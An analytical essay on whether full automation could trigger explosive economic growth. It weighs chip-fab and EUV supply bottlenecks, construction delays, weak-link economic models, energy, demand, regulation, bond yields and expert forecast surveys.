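Growth may have accelerated in the past because larger populations produced more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer tested this theory in 1993 with a natural experiment. Rising seas cut several regions off from each other about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by size. This fits the theory, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

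The dates in Davidson's 2021 work allow another rough test. World economic growth took about 500 years to rise tenfold to 3% a year, roughly a thirteenth as long as the previous tenfold rise. If that pattern had continued, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

Growth stayed near 3%. Falling birth rates are a reasonable explanation, but if so, the acceleration ended at about the time economists could first measure growth properly.

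The main criticism is that the older data are unreliable. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, and estimates of ancient populations involve a lot of guesswork. Smooth acceleration fits these numbers, but so do a few separate jumps in the growth rate, such as those from the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. If a feedback loop caused growth to accelerate, full automation could restore the loop and make growth accelerate again. If growth rose in jumps, full automation might be one more jump, to a much higher rate that then stayed about the same.

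History is better evidence that the growth rate can rise tenfold than that it would keep rising. For most of the period that Kremer's theory describes, the population took centuries to double, so people had plenty of time to spread ideas and try them out. There is no historical case in which the number of researchers doubled every year and useful discoveries kept pace.

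## Could chip factories grow fast enough even with free labour?

Free labour would barely speed up chip production in the first two or three years, because chipmakers mostly wait for equipment, buildings and test results. Over a decade, robots could speed it up much more, since they could also help make the equipment and buildings. If new capacity took three years to start producing, an industry that could otherwise double every year would still double about every 2.4 years.

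### A Samsung engineer's forecast

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States argues in detail that AI would hardly change the growth of chip production, even if it could suddenly do all office work, including engineering and planning, at ten times human speed. The industry association SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year without such a breakthrough. The engineer thinks AI would raise this to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoids arrived at the same time. After three years, capacity would be 59–65% larger than at the start instead of 48% larger.

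The extra three or four percentage points are the engineer's guess from experience, not the result of a model. The engineer is also much less sure about what future AI could do than about how fabs work. The obstacles behind the figure are real, but the figure therefore deserves little weight.

The engineer argues that a lack of workers doesn't hold fabs back for long. Machines already move and process the wafers in leading fabs, and an entry-level technician can train in eight to ten weeks, which is less time than anyone would need to build a large robot industry.

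The plans for Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas, show how little of the investment depends on staff. Its first phase will cost $16.8 billion and the site will employ 3,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). That is $5.6 million per job, about 14 times the average for American manufacturing.

### More chips or sooner chips

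Robots could help by increasing the number of chips made each year or by shortening the wait before the first chips appear. A distillery that buys more barrels can sell more ten-year-old whisky, but each barrel still takes ten years. The times in the table come from the engineer, and the last two columns give a rough judgement for each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Time today | Could more robots widen the flow? | Could they shorten the wait? |
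|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 12–18 months from order to delivery | Yes, once suppliers have expanded | Somewhat |
| Building a fab | 2–4 years | Yes | Yes |
| Processing a wafer | Months | Only by helping to make more machines | Hardly |
| Raising the yield | 1–2 years for a new process | Only by helping to make more machines | Hardly, though AI could |
| Testing reliability | Weeks to months | Yes, with more test equipment | No |
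| Proving that robots can do repairs | At least months | No | No |

### How many EUV machines can ASML make?

In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65. The engineer gives 65 as ASML's yearly output in one place, but mistakenly gives it as quarterly output in another. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110.

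These increases are quick because they don't need new clean rooms. ASML told investors that it would achieve them in its existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Much larger increases will require construction, and ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. By October, it expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and was looking for ways to expand capacity by more than 30% in 2028. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

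ASML also depends on specialised suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the extraordinarily smooth mirrors its machines need. Robots could staff more polishing and assembly lines, but somebody would have to build those lines first, and workers would still have to test and adjust each machine. Assembling a machine takes four to five months, and installing it at the fab brings the total to seven to nine. Working around the clock might shorten that, but would not reduce it to days.

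Even so, ASML's plans make the engineer's forecast look low. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, adding 65, 85 and 110 in successive years would give them 560 by the end of 2028. That is growth of about 23% a year without any breakthrough in AI or robotics. Advanced chip output would probably grow more slowly, since newer chips need more EUV steps per wafer, but the 14% starting point may already be out of date.

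The engineer said it would be convincing evidence of faster growth if ASML went from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plans would take it to a little over half that number in that time. If its output kept growing by 30% a year, it would pass 200 in 2031.

Chipmakers can also get more output from the machines they already have. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades was €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). But a faster EUV machine raises output only if the rest of the fab can keep up, and each machine can only be upgraded so far.

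### Building the fab

Robots could probably save the most time in construction. The engineer expects AI planning to cut three to six months from a project and thinks the rest would be hard to shorten. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, bad weather stops work, and crews can't install equipment until the building is ready.

The engineer's figures suggest that much of the wait is avoidable. Building a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and 18 in Taiwan. Concrete sets at the same speed in both countries, so the extra 20 months must come from things like permits, the supply of skilled workers and contractors' experience. Robots that had already built ten fabs could help with the shortage of skilled workers and experience. They could also work at night and make large sections of the building in a factory.

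A fab still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and originally planned to open it in 2024. The company is now installing and testing equipment, and may begin trial runs in the second half of December 2026 and commercial production in 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*). Part of the delay came from a lack of customers, which free construction labour would not have fixed.

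### Learning to make chips that work

At first, many of the chips from a new manufacturing process don't work. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers through the fab, looking for the cause of the defects, changing the settings and trying again. Each wafer takes months to process, so each round is slow.

Suppose a fab needs five trials, one after another, to reach a good yield, and each takes three months to run and one month to analyse. The whole process then takes 20 months. AI that analysed the results instantly would cut this to 15 months. If it also found better changes to try, so that three trials were enough, the process would take nine months. Adding robots would not change these figures, because machines already move the wafers.

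The engineer, who works on yield, doesn't think simulations can replace these trials. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and nobody fully understands how all the steps interact. Sensors may miss the cause, and some defects appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. These are good reasons not to skip the trials, but weaker evidence that fabs couldn't manage with fewer. Engineers can also test some changes on a short sequence of steps, without waiting for a finished chip.

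New equipment can also take years to bring into production. ASML shipped the first of its High NA EUV machines, which print finer patterns than earlier ones, to Intel in December 2023. Intel has now begun using the technology in volume production of some laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). It qualified particular layers of the chip on both the old and new machines and got matching yields. This took about two and a half years, even though Intel is one of the world's most experienced chipmakers.

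Copying existing fabs should be an easier way to grow. A second fab that uses the same equipment and settings as the first can start with most production problems already solved. An automated industry could therefore increase output faster by building the same fab many times, though it would give up some improvements in chip technology.

Reliability tests are harder to avoid. Some faults in chips and equipment develop only after weeks or months of use. Engineers can age chips faster with heat and higher voltage, but too much of either causes failures that would never happen in normal use. More robots and test stations would let a company test more products at once, but would not shorten any single test.

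### When a free robot is too expensive

A repair robot could also do more harm than good. The engineer gives the example of a robot that confuses two similar seals and fits the wrong one. The resulting leak could ruin wafers that had already spent months in the fab.

Downtime alone would make such mistakes expensive. The engineer puts the price of an EUV machine at about $300 million. Spread over five years, that is almost $7,000 an hour, whether or not the machine is running. A technician might cost $50 an hour, so a robot that did the same job for free would still lose the fab money if it caused more than one extra hour of downtime for every 140 hours it worked.

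Fabs would therefore want months of evidence before they let robots repair their most valuable machines. The engineer expects even perfect robots to raise output by less than 1%, because technicians make few mistakes. That sounds right for a well-run fab with enough staff, but it doesn't apply to a hundred new fabs that all need experienced technicians at once. Robots that could share their training would be most useful in that situation.

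### What a delay does to growth

A simple equation shows how much a delay slows growth:

g × e^(g × T) = a

Here g is the growth rate, T is the delay in years between starting to build new capacity and getting chips from it, and a is the capacity the industry starts building each year as a share of what is already running. The number e is about 2.718.

The equation holds because the capacity opening today was started T years ago, when the industry was smaller. If the industry grows at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(g × T). New capacity therefore arrives at a rate of a ÷ e^(g × T), which must equal g.

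With no delay, g equals a, so the industry doubles every year when a is 0.69. The next table keeps a at 0.69 and changes only the delay.

| Delay | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 34% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |

For the three-year delay, g is 0.29. Putting this into the equation gives 0.29 × e^0.87, which is 0.69 as required.

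Delay slows growth but does not by itself stop it. The equation gives a positive growth rate however long the delay, although a real industry would also have to replace worn-out equipment. The chip industry would still grow more slowly than the rest of an automated economy, which in Binder's calculations doubles in under two years even with construction delays.

The waiting time also can't explain why the engineer's forecast is so low. With a three-year delay, the industry must start new capacity equal to about 28% of its existing capacity each year to grow 18% a year, and 69% to grow 34% a year. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how much equipment the industry can get, and less on how long a fab takes to build.

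Either problem would be worth solving. If a is 0.69 and the delay is three years, the doubling time is 2.4 years. Halving the delay would cut it to 1.8 years, and doubling the amount of new capacity that the industry starts each year would cut it to 1.7.

The equation describes steady growth, which takes time to reach. If capable robots appeared tomorrow and fabs took three years to build, the only fabs to open in that time would be ones that companies had already started.

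### What happens after three years?

The engineer asks what AI would do to chip production over the next decade but gives numbers only for the first two to three years. This is the forecast's main weakness as an argument against an industrial explosion, because a fab that takes two to four years to build would contribute little or nothing in that time, however cheap labour became.

The forecast also assumes that AI and robots could hardly change equipment supply, though companies could automate ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers just as they could automate a fab. ASML's plans show that strong demand can already raise output by 30% a year with human workers.

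Automating the suppliers would also take time, and some of that time would add to the fab's own delay. If a mirror maker needed two years to build a new plant before ASML could make extra machines, and the fabs then took another three, the total delay would be five years. An industry with an a of 0.69 would then double every 3.1 years. Companies could shorten the delay by expanding at every level at once, but each would have to rely on the others to finish on time.

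Chipmakers could avoid the need for EUV machines by using older manufacturing processes. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, using only an older kind of lithography called deep ultraviolet (DUV). ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. Companies also understand these older processes well, so they would have less to learn about yield at a new fab.

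Older chips, however, do less work and use more electricity for the same amount of computing. If an older chip did a quarter of the work of a new one of the same size, the industry would need four times as many wafers for the same computing power, along with more power stations. That might be acceptable in an economy with plenty of robots, since they could put up the extra buildings and power stations. But ASML plans to raise its DUV capacity by the same 30% a year, so making older chips would still depend on scarce equipment.

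The engineer's forecast is therefore believable for the first two or three years, and perhaps a little low. It is much less informative about the following seven, when new suppliers and fabs could start producing.

### How fast is AI chip output growing now?

TSMC's revenue, a rough guide to how fast chip production is growing, rose by about 32% in 2025. Growth then sped up, and Nordqvist links to a report that revenue in August 2026 was 53.3% higher, evidently compared with a year earlier. These figures include phone chips and price rises, so they don't measure AI chip output directly. Foxconn forecast that its shipments of AI server racks would more than double in 2026, which suggests that AI hardware is growing faster than TSMC as a whole.

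AI chip production can grow much faster than total fab capacity because it can take capacity from other products. Suppose AI chips start with 10% of all advanced wafers and the number of wafers they use doubles every year, while total capacity grows by 14% a year.

| Year | Total wafers | For AI chips | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 114 | 20 | 94 |
| 2 | 130 | 40 | 90 |
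| 3 | 148 | 80 | 68 |
| 4 | 169 | 160 | 9 |

The numbers are made up, but any real shift would follow the same pattern. For the first two years, other chip buyers hardly notice. By the fourth year, almost no advanced chips are left for phones and laptops, and a fifth doubling is impossible. After that, the number of AI wafers can grow only as fast as total fab capacity, although better designs could still get more computing power from each wafer. Rapid growth in AI chips today is therefore weak evidence that fabs could expand at the same pace.

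The main shortage in the supply chain has also shifted. In 2025 it was advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to stacks of fast memory, and in 2026 it was the memory itself. StatementDog reports 75% growth in ASML's memory business, which ASML attributed to customers expanding production of both ordinary memory and the kind used in AI chips. New generations of memory also need more EUV steps, so memory makers are competing with TSMC for EUV machines.

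None of these shortages was mainly a shortage of workers. Chipmakers respond to them by ordering equipment, and Xinhua quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that customers keep raising their forecasts. More robots would help only if they worked at the companies that make the scarce parts.

### Musk's Terafab

Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, is a useful test of how fast a company with a lot of money and in a hurry can build fabs. Musk wants it to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, and to process, package and test them all under one roof. The site, about 70 miles from Houston, would have 100 million square feet (about nine square kilometres) of manufacturing space.

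The first phase is much smaller than that suggests. The Samsung engineer puts the cost of one advanced fab at $10–25 billion, so $16.8 billion would pay for about one. ABC News notes that a later expansion could make the total investment much larger.

By late September 2026, builders at Terafab, SpaceX and Tesla's chip factory, had poured concrete foundations and were preparing steel for the next sections (Jin, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, 2026). Musk hopes to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but he called that schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026).

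The equipment schedule leaves little room for delays. The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and might stand idle until the building is ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. That leaves 12 to 15 months to install it, run trial wafers and raise the yield. If installation takes three or four months and each trial takes about three, Terafab would have time for at most three or four trials. A team running its first fab would probably need more, so 2029 or later seems more likely. Licensing a working process from an experienced chipmaker could save some time.

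Musk says that ASML and other important suppliers will speed up their deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). This would help Terafab but wouldn't necessarily increase global chip production. ASML already expects to sell everything it can make in 2027 and 2028, so delivering a machine to Terafab early would probably delay a delivery to another chipmaker. Total output rises only if suppliers expand in response to Terafab's orders.

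They might, because Terafab's long-term plan would need a huge amount of equipment. Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 70% of them for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. That would match about ten of TSMC's "gigafabs", the company's term for sites that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month. Terafab's buyers have already visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months.

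Musk can pay for faster construction and ask for a better place in the queue, which few fab builders can do. Even so, his own schedule allows about two years from foundations to volume production, and at least six before Terafab processes a million wafers a month.

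## What else could hold growth back, and what do economists expect?

If a few essential tasks could only be done by people, they might limit an industrial explosion, though perhaps not until output had grown many times over. Energy, demand and regulation look more likely to slow growth than to stop it. Most economists don't expect explosive growth. In a survey that closed in February 2026, the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year. Even if AI and robots overtook people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast for the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year.

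### When one task holds up the rest

A factory that can weld 1,000 machines a day but has only enough electricians to wire ten can finish only ten. Economists call a task like the wiring a weak link. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Jones also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

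Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out much of the theory in 2019. They treated production as a set of tasks that either people or machines do. The tasks left to people can hold growth down no matter how good machines become at the rest. But growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts:

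gain = (1 ÷ r)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here r is the share of costs spent on tasks machines can't do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, and when σ is one or above, no single task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

The gains from automating only part of the economy are surprisingly small. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If all mental work, roughly a third of the economy, were unlimited and free, output would rise by 18%. If machines did everything except 5% of the work, output would be 3.6 times as large. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the last 5%.

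Binder's limit is much higher. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one.

The two results differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti's formula holds constant the number of people doing the remaining tasks. If 5% of workers do those tasks today and everyone else joins them, 20 times as many people will be doing them, so the gain is 20 times as large.

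| σ | Gain if workers stay where they are | Gain if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20x |
| 0.3 | 3.6x | 72x |
| 0.5 | 20x | 400x |

Binder's figure is therefore correct for the strictest case, in which every product needs a fixed amount of each task. But it depends on everyone being able to do the remaining work. If only half of the freed workers could, the limit would be about tenfold, and if only one in ten could, it would be about threefold. Most people could learn to carry boxes or fit simple parts, especially with AI telling them what to do, but far fewer could learn to find the fault in an etching machine. The hardest tasks to automate may also take people longest to learn.

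Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the economy reaches the limit. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, or about nine to 13 years at two to three years each. By then, wages for the remaining tasks would be very high, giving companies a strong incentive to automate them. This seems reasonable, though it depends on what future robots can do.

Growth also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti list several that people will probably do for decades: comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring, and perhaps the deal, would delay factory construction. The others could limit GDP without limiting steel production. As goods became cheap, people would spend a larger share of their money on nurses and teachers,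 whose output grows slowly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Industrial output could therefore grow explosively while official statistics showed only modest economic growth.

### How long might the weak links last?

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

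If this continues, growth speeds up very slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration.

In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So a model built around weak links can still produce explosive growth, but only once the last weak link disappears. Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

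The historical estimates are shaky because nobody keeps records of which tasks machines took over in which year. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap for American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That range is too wide to support a precise forecast for 2075.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor quotes the simulation's growth rate in 2040 as 13%, which is higher than in the March version of the paper, and predicts at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. The two sides agree on what full automation would do but disagree about when it will arrive. Past machines could each do only a few tasks, so they are a poor guide to robots that could learn many.

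### Energy and materials

Binder doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to prevent an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even if ore became ten times as expensive to dig up, mining would still account for less than a tenth of it. The Earth also holds enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

However, an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of costs. Copper is a minor expense for most manufacturers, but nobody can make an ordinary electric motor without a conductor like it. Binder's argument works as long as miners can supply more by spending more. It is weaker over periods of only a few years, because new mines often take a decade or more to open. Robots could dig faster, but they would still have to wait for exploration and permits.

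Binder expects oil to be the only resource that runs short. Cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which require more capital for the same energy. At today's costs, this would lengthen the doubling time from about one year towards two.

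The long-term energy limit on the number of robots is very distant. 80,000 Hours reports a Forethought estimate that 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots, or more than 10,000 per person alive, if they used energy about as efficiently as a human body.

Building the first few power stations looks like a bigger problem. In Binder's transition from today's economy, the first doubling of electricity output takes about four years. China, the best precedent, took six years to double its generation, from 2000 to 2006. Binder's doubling would also have to happen in a country where generation barely grew between 2007 and 2021.

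A typical power project completed in the United States in 2023 had applied to join the grid almost five years earlier. Grid operators have to study how each project would affect the network, and often have to build new lines before they can connect it. AI could do the studies much faster and robots could help build the lines, but landowners and regulators would still have to agree to the routes.

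Companies can avoid some of this by powering factories with on-site generators or solar panels instead of the grid. That would help new industrial sites more than existing ones, and buyers also have to wait for generators. Six years or more therefore seems a better guess than four for the first doubling of American electricity, unless the government treats it as an emergency. Later doublings could be faster, since robots would by then be making much of the equipment.

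### Who would buy everything?

If robots took most jobs and a few people owned the robots, it might seem that nobody could afford what the robots made. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons to expect enough demand:

- **Wages would rise at first.** Tasks that AI couldn't yet do, including many manual jobs, would become bottlenecks, and employers would pay more for them.
- **Many households own assets.** More than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, and 80,000 Hours expects them to become multimillionaires quickly.
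- **Governments redistribute income.** Taxes take about 25% of US GDP, and most of that goes on welfare.

The first reason is convincing, but it would hold only temporarily. The second is too optimistic. Someone with $100,000 would need a 20-fold gain to reach $2 million, and ordinary households keep much of their wealth in their homes, which may not rise in value as robot companies do. Such gains also wouldn't help the other half of Americans or people in countries without a robot industry. The third depends on changing the tax system. Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages, and they would have to tax the owners of machines instead, who would be unusually powerful.

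But growth doesn't require ordinary people to buy the output. A robot maker's order of steel for a new factory is also demand, and in Binder's fastest-growing economy almost all demand is of this kind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

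Recent US figures show a very mild version of the same combination. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output still grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. AI may have had little to do with either figure, but a falling wage share doesn't rule out fast growth.

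The demand objection is therefore a better argument about who would benefit than about how fast output could grow. Inequality could still slow growth if it turned voters against robots.

### Could governments say no?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from developing or importing the technology. A country whose output doubled every year would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival that started two years later, and much of that output could be weapons.

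Rules that only slow construction would also shift industry between countries. The delay equation for chip factories illustrates how much the gap between Chinese and Western building times could matter. Suppose two countries each start new factories worth 69% of their existing capacity every year. Capacity would double every 1.4 years if factories took nine months to build, as in China, and every two years if they took two years, as in much of the West. After six years, the faster country's industry would be 18 times its original size and the slower one's eight times.

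In a podcast conversation, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss a related worry that authoritarian countries might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, because their governments can more easily clear land for factories and hold down consumption to pay for them. Such a country could therefore lose the race to build advanced AI and still become the dominant industrial power.

These are good reasons to think that one country would find restraint expensive. They count less against an agreement between the main industrial powers, because a permissive country would still need ASML's EUV machines and precision gears that come mostly from Japan and China. Governments have also shown they can act quickly. Binder himself mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release.

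Large factories are also much easier to monitor than software, because inspectors can use satellites to see ten square kilometres of new buildings and the power lines that feed them. An agreement to limit robot factories would be easier to check than one to limit AI research. But it would get harder to enforce as more countries learned to make the parts, and robots can do useful work without the most advanced chips.

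Rivalry between countries can also slow growth. The American ban on new Chinese humanoids protects domestic manufacturers and addresses security fears, but it keeps American companies from buying the cheapest robots. A country that saw its rival pulling ahead might go further and cut off the rival's supplies or attack its factories.

Slow adoption is a milder obstacle. Binder argues that a delay of a few years would matter little, given that nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But those users only had to open a website, whereas a company that wants robots has to buy them, prove that they are safe around people and often redesign the work.

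Regulation and public opposition therefore seem likely to delay an industrial explosion by years and to determine where the factories are built. They could stop it only if all the countries that control the essential equipment wanted to stop it, and still did as the potential profits grew.

### Acemoglu's 1% and the replies

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to US GDP over ten years. He expected companies to find AI worth using for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within a decade, and to cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.7% rise in productivity, and extra investment brings the total effect on GDP to about 1%.

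Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI won't improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years. Other economists have used similar methods with different assumptions, and Karger and colleagues collect several of their results.

| Estimate | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity growth up 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
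| OECD | Labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity growth up 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is at least seven times Acemoglu's, mostly because they expect AI to do more tasks at a profit. These studies all forecast what AI tools will do for an economy that still runs on human labour, not one where robots can do most manual work, so they don't contradict Binder's calculation. If AI took over a large share of office work by 2034, Acemoglu's figure would be much too low, but that still wouldn't show how fast factories could multiply.

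Economists who consider AI that can replace most workers disagree widely about how it would affect growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that it would cause explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%.

### What productivity figures show

US productivity figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and officials often revise them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in American business, excluding farms, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. It later raised that estimate to 4.9%, the fastest rate since 2020.

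The change over a full year is more reliable. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, revised up from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This improvement only returns growth to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year.

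Useful robots should show up first in manufacturing, where productivity fell by 0.1% over the year and has risen by only 0.3% a year since late 2019. This fits the evidence from factories, where most AI-controlled robots are still in trials. These figures are little evidence of what capable robots would do, because nobody has them yet.

### What bond markets expect

Long-term interest rates offer a way to find out what investors believe. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In a simple version of the theory:

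real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth in income per person

The real rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If impatience is 1% and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate should be about 3%. If they expect growth of 30%, it should be about 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that advanced AI was unlikely to arrive soon. They added that rates would also rise if investors feared that AI would kill everyone, since there would be little point in saving. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

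Rates have since risen a lot. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high, as Robertson reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

Some analysts think investors have started to expect faster growth. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that bond yields may partly reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). They considered inflation and government deficits more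 important.

AI also raises interest rates in a way unrelated to future growth, by increasing corporate borrowing. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. They compete for lenders with the US government, whose deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year. A high yield might therefore reflect only high demand for borrowing.

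A real rate of 3% is far too low if investors are confident of an industrial explosion. If they knew that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30%, the 30-year real rate should average about 12% by the formula above.

But a small chance of explosive growth would raise bond yields only slightly. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of that jump and a 90% chance of steady 2% growth, the same theory gives a 30-year rate of only about 3.3%. They would still buy the bond because they would need the money if growth stayed at 2%. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but very weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

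It is uncertain even whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca with opposite conclusions. In one, people rush to buy a share of the AI economy before their wages disappear, which pushes interest rates up. In the other, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This could happen if workers who fear for their wages put their savings into safe bonds, and the extra demand drives yields down.

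### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and about 400 members of the public. Each gave one forecast for the US economy and another for the same economy in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory.

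| Group | Growth expected in 2045–2049 | In the rapid scenario | High-end forecast in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

All figures are median forecasts of yearly growth. The high-end forecasts are growth rates that respondents gave a 10% chance of exceeding. Even these are far below 30%, although some individual AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

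The economists surveyed expected AI to improve. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and a 47% chance to a middle scenario, in which robots wash dishes as quickly as people and taxis drive themselves anywhere. They still expected modest economic growth, for reasons that included slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure.

Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the economists were from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel Prize winners. Respondents spent eight hours on their answers on average, far longer than most surveys take. But few people have experience forecasting unprecedented events, and a forecaster who relies on past growth rates will miss any sharp break.

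Forecasts about robots alone would be easier to check. In April 2026 Epoch AI and Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened a series of questions on the future of robotics. Forecasters who correctly predict how many robots factories make in 2028 could still be wrong about GDP in 2050, but their record would at least show who understands robot production, which is the first step.

### Two kinds of doubt

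80,000 Hours argues that most objections to explosive growth are really doubts about whether sufficiently capable robots will exist. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, which economists take much more seriously.

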